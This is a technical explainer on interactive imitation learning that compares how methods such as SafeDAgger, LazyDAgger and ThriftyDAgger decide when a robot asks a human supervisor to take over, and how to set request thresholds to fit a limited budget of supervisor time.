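# Setting takeover thresholds to an intervention budget and limiting control switching

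## How a learning robot asks a person to take over

Imitation learning trains a robot to do a task by copying a supervisor who can already do it. The supervisor drives a car or guides a robot arm by remote control while a computer records the sensor readings and the supervisor's actions. A learning algorithm then uses the recordings to fit a policy, a function that takes an observation and returns an action. In interactive imitation learning, the supervisor stays available after this first stage to take control or give corrections while the robot acts.

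Some of these systems call the supervisor automatically. At every step the software computes a score, such as how large it predicts the robot's error will be or how unfamiliar the scene is, and requests a takeover when the score rises above a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the supervisor gets so many requests that they can do little else, and if it is too high, the robot often keeps acting when it is wrong.

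### Why recorded demonstrations are not enough

Training on recordings alone is called behavioural cloning. The algorithm looks for the policy whose actions differ least, on average, from the supervisor's in the states that the supervisor visited. The recordings don't cover the states that the supervisor avoided. A careful driver never drifts halfway onto the verge, for example, so the recordings don't show how to steer back from it. Zhang and Cho (2016) write in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a small imperfection in the trained policy is likely to carry the car outside the set of states that the reference driver can reach, where the policy's behaviour becomes unpredictable.

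One mistake therefore tends to lead to others. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the standard bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the supervisor visits, and the task lasts T steps. If mistakes had no effect on later observations, the robot would make about Tε of them. But a mistake at any step can cause mistakes at all the remaining steps, so the total can be as high as T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the two figures are 0.1 and 10 mistakes per run. The second figure is an upper bound, and most tasks will stay below it, but in some the number of mistakes does grow quadratically with T.

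Robots that output continuous quantities, such as steering angles, can fare worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a smooth, deterministic policy's error in execution can exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with task length. This can happen even in systems that damp out disturbances by themselves. Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the supervisor's usual path avoid the problem, and more complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can reduce it. If the dynamics may be unstable, however, there are tasks on which no method that learns from demonstrations alone avoids the exponential growth.

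The classic remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same paper. The robot first learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then acts under its own policy, the supervisor labels each state it visits with the correct action, and the algorithm adds these labelled states to all the earlier data and retrains the policy. Repeating this cycle builds a training set from the situations that the robot's own behaviour produces, including its mistakes. In early rounds, the supervisor's action can also replace the robot's at random, with a probability that shrinks each round. Under the conditions of the proof, the extra cost grows roughly as uTε, where ε measures the error in the states that the robot itself visits, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the run if the supervisor acts from then on. If the supervisor can undo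 a mistake within a few steps, u is small, but if the mistake is beyond repair, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over plain copying disappears.

### From labelling every state to a gate

DAgger needs one label for every state it collects. The driving simulator that Zhang and Cho used runs at 30 decisions a second, so an hour of driving yields 108,000 states.

People also label badly when they are not in control. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, argue that someone who suggests an action without seeing it carried out has to predict its effect, which takes extra mental effort and makes mislabelling more likely. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that when control switches randomly between driver and robot, the driver perceives a lag in the controls and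 adapts to it, so the robot may copy habits the driver would not otherwise have. A half-trained policy is also moving a real machine while these labels are collected.

Later methods therefore ask the supervisor to act only in stretches. A rule called the gate decides at each step whether the system is in autonomous mode, in which the robot acts, or supervisor mode, in which the supervisor acts. An intervention is one unbroken stretch of supervisor mode. In HG-DAgger, a human expert acts as the gate. The expert takes over on seeing the robot enter an unsafe region, keeps exclusive control while guiding it back, and then returns control to the robot. New labels come only from these interventions, and Kelly and colleagues expect this to improve the labels.

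But someone then has to watch the robot the whole time. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) still gives this as the reason for automating the decision, since it is hard to scale to a fleet of robots. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) observes that it is also difficult to know when to hand back control, because the person has to guess how the robot will then behave. In robot-gated methods, software makes the decision by comparing a number, the gate score, with a threshold.

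### SafeDAgger's gate

Zhang and Cho presented such a method, SafeDAgger, in 2016 and published it the following year as *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*. SafeDAgger began the line of methods that extend DAgger with a gate on predicted disagreement, and later papers commonly take it as the starting point. Hoque and colleagues built LazyDAgger on it, and *TubeDAgger* (2025) presents LazyDAgger as its extension. In an earlier algorithm, Confidence-Based Autonomy, the robot pauses and requests a demonstration when its confidence in an action is too low or when the nearest demonstrated state is too far away. Chernova and Veloso describe that algorithm in full in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2014), and *ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) traces it to 2007.

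SafeDAgger's gate is based on action discrepancy, the distance between the action the robot proposes and the one the supervisor takes in the same state. Zhang and Cho used the squared difference between the two steering angles and left out the brake. A state counts as unsafe if its discrepancy exceeds the request threshold, which they write as τ and later papers write as β_H.

Computing the discrepancy requires the supervisor's action, which the gate is meant to avoid requesting at every step. SafeDAgger therefore uses a classifier, a second and simpler network alongside the driving network. Its training data are states for which the supervisor's action is on record. For each state, the algorithm computes the discrepancy, compares it with β_H and labels the state "safe" or "unsafe". The classifier learns to predict this label from the driving network's internal processing of the camera image,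 so after training it needs only the image.

At each step of a drive, the camera delivers an image, the driving network proposes an action, and the classifier estimates the probability that this action lies further than β_H from what the supervisor would do. LazyDAgger writes this estimate as f(s). If f(s) is below 0.5, the robot carries out its action. Otherwise the supervisor acts. The test doesn't depend on who was in control at the previous step, so an intervention ends as soon as f(s) drops below 0.5.

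The cutoff stays fixed at 0.5. Users tune β_H, which is used to label the classifier's training data, so changing it means retraining the classifier. Zhang and Cho chose a value that put roughly a fifth of the initial training examples in the unsafe class.

After each round of driving, the algorithm keeps only the states that the classifier marked unsafe, adds them with the supervisor's actions to the earlier data, and retrains the driving network. It then retrains the classifier, because the states that are hard for the new policy may differ from those that were hard for the old one. The gate therefore changes from round to round even when β_H stays the same.

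The supervisor in these drives was a rule-based program with full knowledge of the road, and it could take over between two camera frames, faster than a person can. Zhang and Cho also trained a version of the classifier to predict the deviation one second ahead, which gives a driver some warning. Hoque and colleagues instead assume that the task can pause while control switches between robot and person, which is reasonable for a robot folding cloth but much less so for a car.

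A single threshold β_H treats a given discrepancy as equally serious everywhere, but a deviation that is harmless on an open road can be fatal beside a wall. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, conclude that one threshold will be too strict far from danger or too lax close to it. They add a second condition, a limit on "doubt", measured by how much the outputs of several separately trained networks vary in the same state. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, use two different scores: the novelty of the state and the risk that the robot will fail to finish the task from there. Reward-DAgger, the most recent of these methods, tracks an estimate of task progress and requests help when progress falls or stalls.

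A better score makes the threshold easier to set, but a threshold is still needed. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that the thresholds in ThriftyDAgger control how often interventions happen, while the value of those interventions depends on how accurate the two estimates are.

### What a higher threshold saves and what it lets through

A made-up run of ten steps shows the tradeoff. The gate score here is the predicted action discrepancy, and someone has checked afterwards whether the robot's proposed action was right at each step. The last three columns show who acts under three request thresholds.

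| Step | Gate score | Robot's proposed action | β_H = 0.2 | β_H = 0.3 | β_H = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | right | robot | robot | robot |
| 2 | 0.10 | right | robot | robot | robot |
| 3 | 0.35 | right | supervisor | supervisor | robot |
| 4 | 0.45 | wrong | supervisor | supervisor | robot (error) |
| 5 | 0.80 | wrong | supervisor | supervisor | supervisor |
| 6 | 0.28 | right | supervisor | robot | robot |
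| 7 | 0.25 | wrong | supervisor | robot (error) | robot (error) |
| 8 | 0.15 | right | robot | robot | robot |
| 9 | 0.40 | wrong | supervisor | supervisor | robot (error) |
| 10 | 0.10 | right | robot | robot | robot |

At a threshold of 0.3, the gate calls the supervisor at four steps but misses a wrong action at step 7. A step where the robot acts wrongly and the gate does not ask for help is an undetected error. Raising the threshold to 0.5 cuts the supervisor's steps from four to one but raises the undetected errors from one to three. Of the three steps no longer given to the supervisor, the robot could manage only step 3 alone.

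Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches the error at step 7, but it also calls in the supervisor at step 6, where the robot was right. The problem is that the wrong action at step 7 got a low score. Lowering the threshold can compensate for this only by also calling in the supervisor at other steps with similar scores.

The table uses the same ten states for every threshold, but in a real run the states would change with the threshold. An uncorrected error at step 4 changes the state the robot reaches at step 5, and errors can start to compound again, which is the problem DAgger was meant to fix. The count of three undetected errors may therefore understate the harm from using the highest threshold.

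Anyone tuning such a gate must decide when the robot should ask for help, when it should take back control, and how much help it may use in total. SafeDAgger uses a single test for the first two decisions. This is simple, but control switches back and forth when the score hovers around the cutoff. LazyDAgger addresses this problem with a second, lower threshold. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) treats ending an intervention as a separate problem, and also criticises thresholds fixed in advance because the policy keeps changing as it learns.

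SafeDAgger has no direct setting for how much help the robot requests. Its β_H is a distance between two steering angles, so a user can't tell from it how many requests an hour of driving will produce. Supervisors do know how often they can interrupt other work and for how long. ThriftyDAgger therefore lets the user set the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help, and derives the request thresholds from that share. The user still has to choose what to count, because the number of requests can stay the same while the supervisor burden rises, meaning the time lost to switching and to acting for the robot. In the run above, thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 both lead to two interventions, but the supervisor acts for six steps under one and four under the other.

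## Choosing what to budget and pricing a handoff

A cap on requests limits how often the robot interrupts the supervisor. A cap on context switches (changes of control in either direction) does almost the same, because each answered request normally leads to two switches. A cap on supervisor actions limits how long the supervisor operates the robot. A cap on total time covers both operating and switching, but applying it requires knowing how long a switch takes.

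The number of takeovers and the share of time under human control can move in opposite directions. *AURA* (2026), which describes a system for shared control in urban navigation, measures the two separately, counting takeovers per unit of time. The shortest takeover in its simulations lasted 0.2 seconds, and further runs assumed takeovers of 1, 2 and 3 seconds. Longer takeovers were less frequent because each covered later moments when the person would otherwise have had to step in again, but the human share of control rose. Capping only the number of requests therefore favours long takeovers, while capping only human time favours short ones.

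### Two formulas for supervisor burden

The LazyDAgger paper combines switching and operating time in one figure, the supervisor burden B:

B = L·C + D

Here C is the expected number of context switches in an episode (one run of the task), counted in both directions, and D is the expected number of supervisor actions in that episode. L is the switch latency, the time the supervisor loses to each switch, including breaking off other work, taking the controls and working out what the robot is doing. Time is measured throughout in units of one supervisor action.

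Hoque and colleagues illustrate the formula with a supervisor who takes control ten times for two actions each. This requires 20 switches, so the burden is 20L + 20. If the supervisor instead takes control twice for ten actions each, there are four switches and the burden is 4L + 20. The robot gets 20 actions of help either way. With L = 5, the burden is 120 time units for the first pattern and 40 for the second. With L = 0, it is 20 for both.

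The ThriftyDAgger paper, by an overlapping team, has a different version:

B = C·(L + I)

In this formula, C counts only switches from the robot to the supervisor, so it equals the number of interventions. I is the expected number of supervisor actions per intervention, and L is the combined latency of both switches. The two versions agree if the user doubles the first formula's L before entering it in the second. For ten interventions of two actions with a latency of 5 in each direction, Hoque and colleagues' second formula gives 10·(10 + 2) = 120, as before. Entering 5 instead of 10 would give 70. Keeping L as the latency of a single switch and writing the second formula as B = C·(2L + I) helps avoid this mistake.

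In both papers, the robot's goal is to match the supervisor while keeping B below a limit that the supervisor chooses. Neither algorithm enforces that limit directly. ThriftyDAgger instead limits the number of interventions, on the argument that this number determines most of the burden when switches are slow. Both formulas also leave out the robot's mistakes, so a robot that never asks for help has a burden of zero, however often it fails.

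### When fewer switches justify longer interventions

LazyDAgger switches less often than SafeDAgger because it keeps the supervisor in control for longer, which can mean more supervisor actions. It therefore saves time only if each switch is slow enough. Hoque and colleagues call the break-even point the cutoff latency, L*. For any L above L*, LazyDAgger has the lower burden. Setting the two burdens equal and solving for L gives:

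L* = (LazyDAgger's supervisor actions − SafeDAgger's supervisor actions) / (SafeDAgger's switches − LazyDAgger's switches)

In one experiment, a human supervisor helped a physical robot smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth, in ten trials with each gate. For each action, the supervisor specified a complete pick-and-place move by clicking and dragging on an image. The SafeDAgger trials took 53 switches and 34 supervisor actions in total, and the LazyDAgger trials took 21 switches and 43 actions. LazyDAgger took nine more actions but 32 fewer switches, so it required less supervisor time whenever a switch took more than 9/32, or about 0.28, of the time of an action. If a switch took as long as an action, the totals would be the time of 87 actions for SafeDAgger and 64 for LazyDAgger.

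Hoque and colleagues report four more cutoffs, all from simulations in which a program acted as the supervisor.

| Task | Supervisor | L*, in supervisor actions |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (simulated running) | program | 0.0 |
| Physical cloth folding | person | 0.28 |
| Simulated cloth smoothing | program | 1.5 |
| Walker2D (simulated two-legged walking) | program | 4.3 |
| Ant (simulated four-legged walking) | program | 7.6 |

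A cutoff of zero means that LazyDAgger placed less burden on the supervisor at any latency. On Ant, where the cutoff is high, SafeDAgger used far fewer supervisor actions and so placed less burden on the supervisor below the cutoff, but it produced a worse policy than any of the other methods.

To apply these figures, a user has to convert actions into seconds. In ThriftyDAgger's user study, people steering a simulated robot arm by keyboard took about 2 seconds per action. At that pace, cutoffs of 1.5, 4.3 and 7.6 correspond to about 3, 9 and 15 seconds per switch. A supervisor at the console who can switch in 2 seconds (L = 1) would spend less time with SafeDAgger on three of the five tasks. A supervisor who needs a minute to walk to the robot (L = 30) would spend less time with LazyDAgger on all five. If the supervisor instead gives ten commands a second, even the highest cutoff is under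 a second, which is shorter than almost any human handoff.

### How long a handoff takes

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound from an experiment in which 20 people supervised a real four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. As a second task, each participant checked the labels of objects the robot had detected. When the robot raised an alert, the participant decided whether to help and, if so, placed a waypoint on a map to guide it.

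After an alert, the robot took an average of 14.0 seconds to resume exploring effectively when fixed rules triggered the alert and 11.0 seconds when a learned policy did. The difference was not statistically significant, and both standard deviations were above 10 seconds. These times include placing the waypoint and the robot's own recovery, so the switch to the supervisor must have been shorter on average. They don't include the time a participant needed to get back into the object-checking task. At 2 seconds per action, 11 to 14 seconds is 5.5 to 7 actions, which is above every cutoff in the table except Ant's.

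Researchers have timed handoffs more often in partly automated cars, where the driver is already at the wheel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with individual study means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The review defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving, but a driver can start steering before understanding the situation. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge responding to transition demands*, a report on the UK government's website, cites studies in which drivers took 3 to 20 seconds to regain awareness of their surroundings. Someone operating a robot remotely has to build up the same awareness from camera images, so the drivers' times are probably low estimates for remote operators.

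Takeover times also vary widely around the average. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), cited in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), found that takeovers without urgency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow ones. The mean is the right summary for a time budget because B rises in proportion to L. A median would leave out much of the time taken by the slow cases. The slow cases also determine how long the robot must be able to wait safely. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that a driverless Aurora truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request goes unanswered.

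The network accounts for little of the delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, based on replies from seven driverless-vehicle companies in 2026. In its reply, Waymo wrote that advice reaches a car within "a matter of seconds" of a request. Giving advice is easier than taking over, since Waymo's staff don't control the car and they wait for requests instead of breaking off other work.

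Ten seconds per switch is a reasonable first guess for a supervisor who has another task at the same desk. The site's own measurements should replace it once someone has timed a few dozen handoffs, including the return to the other task.

### A request budget does not limit human time

In the main simulation experiment with ThriftyDAgger, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Hoque and colleagues set the request budget α, the target share of time steps with a request, to 0.01. Over 10,000 steps of training, the robot started 84 interventions, or 0.84 per 100 steps.

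The paper lists 6,840 human actions for ThriftyDAgger, but 2,687 of these come from demonstrations recorded before the robot began to act. Subtracting them leaves 4,153 steps in which the supervisor controlled the robot, or 42% of the training run. The same subtraction works for the other algorithms.

| Algorithm | Interventions | Supervisor steps | Steps per intervention | Human share of control |
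|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 4.6 | 15% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 12.1 | 10% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 13.8 | 17% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 49.4 | 42% |

LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger interrupted the supervisor almost equally often, but ThriftyDAgger took four times as many supervisor steps. Hoque and colleagues describe the burden as similar when switches are slow, but that is true only when they are very slow. If each switch takes L = 10 steps, the burden is 2,636 steps for LazyDAgger and 5,833 for ThriftyDAgger. The gap shrinks to about 12% at L = 200, which is nearly seven minutes per switch at 2 seconds a step. The extra help did improve the robot, which completed the task without help in 73 of 100 attempts after training with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 48 for LazyDAgger.

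The other ThriftyDAgger experiments, which used the same α = 0.01, also show that the number of requests is a poor guide to human time. A simulated block-stacking task had 153 interventions in 10,000 steps, nearly twice as many as the ring task, yet the human share was again 42%. When a physical surgical robot learned to route a cable around pegs, it had 27 interventions in 1,500 steps and the human share was 23%. In the ring task, the share fell to 20% after training because interventions had shortened to about 16 steps each.

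Changing α affects only when an intervention starts. A separate hand-back rule determines when it ends, and a strict rule can keep the supervisor busy for a long time after a single request.

### Converting minutes per hour into a request budget

Supervisors usually know how many minutes they can spare. To turn this into a value of α, let m be the available share of the supervisor's time, so that six minutes an hour gives m = 0.1. One intervention takes 2L + I steps, including both switches. The robot can ask for help only while it is acting, so α works in practice as a rate per step of autonomous mode, and the robot acts for 1/α steps on average between interventions. If it waits during both switches, the supervisor's share of the time is:

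m = (2L + I) / (1/α + 2L + I)

Solving for α gives:

α = m / ((1 − m)·(2L + I))

Suppose a step takes 2 seconds, a switch takes 10 seconds (L = 5), and an intervention lasts 50 steps, as it did in the ring task. Including the switches at both ends, each intervention takes 60 steps, or two minutes. With six minutes available per hour, α = 0.1 / (0.9 × 60) ≈ 0.0019, which allows three requests an hour. If interventions last only five steps, each takes 30 seconds with the switches, and six minutes is enough for twelve requests. The table gives α for other cases, with the number of requests per hour in brackets.

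| Time available per hour | I = 5 steps | I = 15 steps | I = 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0.0035 (6) | 0.0021 (3.6) | 0.0009 (1.5) |
| 6 minutes | 0.0074 (12) | 0.0044 (7.2) | 0.0019 (3) |
| 15 minutes | 0.0222 (30) | 0.0133 (18) | 0.0056 (7.5) |

Running the calculation in reverse is a useful check on a value copied from a paper. With α = 0.01 and interventions of 50 steps, the supervisor's share is 60 / (100 + 60), or 37.5%. That is more than 22 minutes an hour, nearly four times what a supervisor with six minutes an hour can give.

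The main weakness of the calculation is that I is unknown until the robot has run. A user can estimate it from a trial run but has to update it whenever the policy or the hand-back rule changes. The actual request rate can also differ from the target. In the ring task, α = 0.01 implies 100 robot steps between interventions, but the average was 70.

If one person supervises several robots, α has to fall roughly in proportion to their number. Three robots sharing the six minutes in the example would each get an α of about 0.0006, but two may still need help at the same moment, and one would have to wait. Staffing figures give a rough idea of how much help a large fleet can get. Waymo told the Senate inquiry that it has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars. If all the cars were on the road, each could receive at most 84 seconds of attention an hour, or about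 2% of its time. We don't know how much of this the cars use, because all seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their vehicles get help.

The formula gives the amount of help the supervisor can provide, which may be much less than the robot needs. Suppose the robot makes a mistake every 100 steps on average and, with α = 0.0019, asks for help about every 540 steps. Even if every request coincides with a mistake, the robot makes more than four out of five mistakes without asking for help.

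### What interruptions cost the supervisor

The burden formulas measure only time, but interruptions may also tire people or disrupt their other work. Hoque and colleagues tested this with ten participants, each supervising three simulated robots doing the ring task. Between requests, participants played a card-matching memory game. A chime signaled them to switch screens and help, and robots that requested help at the same time waited in a queue. With HG-DAgger, where the person decides when to step in, participants watched all three robots instead of playing. Each session lasted 350 steps. The table shows averages per session, with idle time as the mean number of steps robots spent waiting.

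| Algorithm | Interventions | Supervisor actions | Pairs found | Robot tasks completed | Idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | no game | 5.1 | not measured |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 17.7 | 3.0 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 20.9 | 5.1 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 33.0 | 9.2 | 25.8 |

Participants then rated mental demand and frustration from 1 to 5 on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Both ratings were lower for LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger than for SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger. Participants found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots under HG-DAgger. Under SafeDAgger, they felt that they were repeatedly called on to help the robots in very similar situations.

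The comparison between SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger comes closest to isolating the effect of switching. LazyDAgger more than halved the number of interventions but cut supervisor actions by only 6%. Participants were less frustrated but found only about three more pairs, a small gain given a standard deviation of about eight. Game scores depended mainly on free time. Dividing the pairs found by the time participants were not operating a robot gives 6.4 pairs per minute with SafeDAgger, 6.5 with LazyDAgger and 7.6 with ThriftyDAgger. In this study, then, limiting the total time spent operating robots would have helped game scores, while limiting switches would have reduced frustration. However, switching only required a change of screen, and slower handoffs would also have left less time for the game.

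A very small request budget could increase the supervisor's workload if it leaves them feeling that they have to keep watching the robot. Jiang and colleagues also ran ten-minute sessions in which the Spot robot raised no alerts and participants had to notice problems themselves. Their average workload score on the same questionnaire, here on a longer scale, was 51.5. It was 43.8 with fixed alert rules, which produced 17 alerts per session, and 39.5 with the learned policy, which produced about 11. The robot also explored the least ground without alerts, 569 square metres compared with 596 under the fixed rules and 678 under the learned policy. Participants said that alerts helped most when they were focused on the object-checking task.

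## Setting the request threshold from a target rate

A request budget is a rate, such as one request per 100 robot steps, but the gate's threshold is a value on the scale of its score. Developers have set the threshold to flag a fixed share of recorded data, tuned it by trial and error, or based it on the moments when people took over. The only method that starts from the budget sets the threshold from the scores in the robot's own runs.

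### A fixed share of the recorded data

Zhang and Cho set SafeDAgger's threshold β_H at 0.0025, which put 22.3% of the initial training examples in the unsafe class. The score is a squared difference, so this threshold means a steering error of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The share of about a fifth is a convention that isn't based on how much harm a steering error does or how much time a supervisor has.

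The rule is quick because it needs only recordings, and the share of states marked unsafe carries over to new tasks better than the threshold does. Hoque and colleagues ran SafeDAgger on the ring task with a β_H of 0.008, more than three times Zhang and Cho's value, and this threshold marked about 20% of states as unsafe.

The share of flagged data doesn't predict how much help the robot will request. On Zhang and Cho's test tracks, the first trained policy gave up control for 7.11% of the time without traffic and 10.81% with traffic. In the ring task, the supervisor acted in 15% of the training steps. The classifier may explain part of the gap, because with a cutoff of 0.5 it flags fewer states as unsafe than the labels do if it can't tell safe and unsafe states apart well. The number of requests also depends on how the flagged steps cluster, since a long stretch of them can count as a single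 request.

### Tuning by hand

For LazyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues started from the 20% share and then adjusted the threshold by hand. Each new value required another run of the experiment, because changing the threshold changes which states the robot visits and what data it learns from. They consider these repeated runs an unnecessary burden on the supervisor. In the ring task, LazyDAgger's 996 supervisor steps would take 33 minutes at 2 seconds each, so trying nine settings would take a person about five hours, not counting handoffs.

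Trial runs have the advantage of showing both the burden and the quality of the resulting policy. Hoque and colleagues tested nine threshold settings in each of three environments. The burden jumped at the lowest β_H, while high values sometimes reduced the trained policy's reward.

*TubeDAgger* reports a newer test of LazyDAgger's sensitivity, which used a program as the supervisor and five runs per setting. The table shows the rewards for three of the simulated tasks.

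| Hand-back threshold | Request threshold | Inverted double pendulum | Inverted pendulum | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 8,953 | 1,000 | 7,963 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 8,863 | 1,000 | 8,018 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2,692 | 1,000 | 5,885 |
| 1 | 3 | 1,928 | 710 | 5,473 |
| 2 | 5 | 268 | 24 | 5,241 |

Poor threshold settings ruined both pendulum policies, but the request threshold was not always the cause. Doubling it from 0.5 to 1 made almost no difference when the hand-back threshold stayed at 0.1. With the request threshold fixed at 1, raising the hand-back threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the double pendulum's reward by more than two thirds. Someone who tunes only the request threshold, β_H, could therefore miss the cause of a bad result. The study took about 1,000 training runs of up to 15 minutes each, which is feasible only when no person has to supervise them.

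*TubeDAgger* rescales the gate score to shorten the search for thresholds. Before training, the algorithm computes a "tube", a region that should contain the expert's states at each moment of an episode. The score is the robot's distance from the centre of the tube, measured in tube radii. On the double pendulum, three of the four threshold pairs tested gave a reward of about 9,080, but the pair 0.9 and 1 gave only 5,577. In HalfCheetah, the rewards ranged from 7,338 to below zero. Rescaling makes a first guess easier, but the user still can't predict the number of requests from it.

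### Learning the threshold from takeovers

HG-DAgger sets its threshold using the moments when the supervisor takes over. At each takeover, Kelly and colleagues recorded the robot's doubt (how much its networks disagreed). They set the threshold at the mean doubt over the last quarter of takeovers. They left out earlier takeovers because those involved policies less like the final one.

To test the threshold, they started a simulated car in difficult positions close to obstacles. Doubt was below the threshold at some positions and above it at others. From the low-doubt positions, the trained policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre and left the road 0.6 times per kilometre. From the high-doubt positions, it had 7.5 collisions and left the road 12.1 times per kilometre. A second test, on 40 random obstacle layouts, measured how well the threshold separated free space from obstacles and off-road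 areas. The learned threshold was close to the best possible. In an example layout, tripling it marked dangerous areas as safe, and dividing it by three marked safe areas as dangerous.

This threshold reflects a person's judgement of danger, unlike the 20% rule or a request budget. Kelly and colleagues contrast it with the rule in Confidence-Based Autonomy, which they consider ad hoc. That rule sets a distance threshold at three times the average nearest-neighbour distance in the data.

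However, they used the learned threshold only to analyse the finished policy. Using it in a live gate would raise two problems. Because the threshold is a mean, some of the takeovers it was calculated from, perhaps about half, happened at lower doubt. In those cases the gate would have requested help after the person took over, or not at all. The log also omits the moments when doubt was equally high but the person left the robot alone, so it can't be used to work out how often the gate would request help. A user who already has such a log can find out by counting the steps in the robot's runs where doubt exceeds the threshold. If the count is above the budget, the supervisor doesn't have enough time to help as readily as the person in the log did.

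### The quantile rule

ThriftyDAgger starts from the budget and sets the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores in states that the robot has visited. With α = 0.01, 1% of those scores lie above the threshold. A user can apply the rule to any gate score for which higher values mean more need of help:

1. Fix the policy and the scoring method, let the robot run from ordinary starting positions, and record the score at every step.
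2. Sort the n scores from highest to lowest.
3. Multiply n by α and round down to get k, the number of steps at which the gate may ask.
4. Set β_H to the score in position k + 1, and have the robot ask whenever a score is strictly above β_H.

Suppose a run gives 1,000 scores and the highest eleven are 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.81, 0.79, 0.76, 0.74, 0.73, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.68. With α = 0.01, k is 10 and β_H is the eleventh-highest score, 0.68, so ten scores are above it. With the budget of 0.0019 calculated earlier for a supervisor who has six minutes an hour, k is 1 and β_H is the second-highest score, 0.88, so the threshold depends on only the two highest scores.

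The rule counts every step with a high score, but several consecutive high scores may lead to only one request. If the ten high scores fall at steps 212–215, 640–642 and 871–873, the robot would request help at steps 212, 640 and 871, and the supervisor would already be in control at the other seven. The request rate would be 0.3%. To use the full budget, the user can count each stretch of high scores once and lower β_H until there are ten stretches above it. This assumes that each intervention resolves the difficulty. If the supervisor hands back control too early, the robot may request help two or three times in the same stretch. Counting steps protects the supervisor's time better, but it may leave help unused while the robot makes mistakes that the supervisor could have corrected.

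Setting the threshold at a quantile of the scores fixes how often the robot asks for help, regardless of whether it acts wrongly in 0.1% of steps or 10%. Setting it from a target rate of missed errors instead requires records of which actions were wrong. A quantile threshold also fits only the policy that produced the scores, so it goes out of date as the robot learns.

### Sampling error in a small tail

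A threshold based on ten high scores out of 1,000 is imprecise, because another run of the same robot would produce a different ten. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the request rate is approximately:

√(α(1 − α) / n)

For α = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is 0.31 percentage points, nearly a third of the target. The exact distribution of the true share of steps above the score in position k + 1 is Beta(k + 1, n − k). The table shows the range that contains the true rate in 95% of cases.

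| Independent scores | Scores above β_H | Standard error | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.31 points | 0.55% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 points | 0.82% to 1.2% |

The error relative to the target is about 1/√(αn), so the number of scores above the threshold matters more than the total. Keeping the error to about 10% takes 100 scores above the threshold, which means 10,000 steps at α = 0.01 but about 53,000 at α = 0.0019. At 2 seconds a step, 53,000 steps take 29 hours. Accepting an error of 20% cuts this to about seven hours.

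These standard errors are too small because scores from successive steps tend to be similar. A robot that has lost its grip on an object will probably have a high score for several steps in a row. If high scores always come in runs of five, the ten in the example come from only two separate events. The standard error then grows by a factor of √5, to 0.70 points with 1,000 scores and 0.22 points with 10,000, as if the user had only 200 or 2,000 independent scores. If the runs vary in length, the error is larger still, because a few long runs can make up most of the tail.

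In the ring task, the scores above the threshold may come from few independent events. To train their risk estimate, Hoque and colleagues had the robot complete ten test episodes at a time, each with at most 175 steps. Ten episodes give at most 1,750 scores, of which 17 would lie above a 1% threshold. All 17 could come from a single episode in which the ring stayed wedged against the cylinder for 17 steps, in which case β_H would depend on one accident.

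More episodes from varied starting positions therefore help more than longer ones. To estimate the error, a user can draw whole episodes at random with replacement, recompute β_H, and repeat a few hundred times. Drawing individual steps would break up the runs and make the threshold look more precise than it is. The user should then count requests in episodes that were not used to set the threshold.

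If the estimate remains uncertain, it is better to start with a threshold near the low end of the plausible range, because a supervisor notices too many requests within an hour or so. If the threshold is too high and the true rate is 0.55%, the robot asks about half as often as planned, and the supervisor can't distinguish it from a robot that rarely needs help. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) weighs the two errors similarly, arguing that an unnecessary request merely produces an ordinary demonstration, while a missed failure can take the robot far from the states that matter for the task.

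### Two gates under one budget

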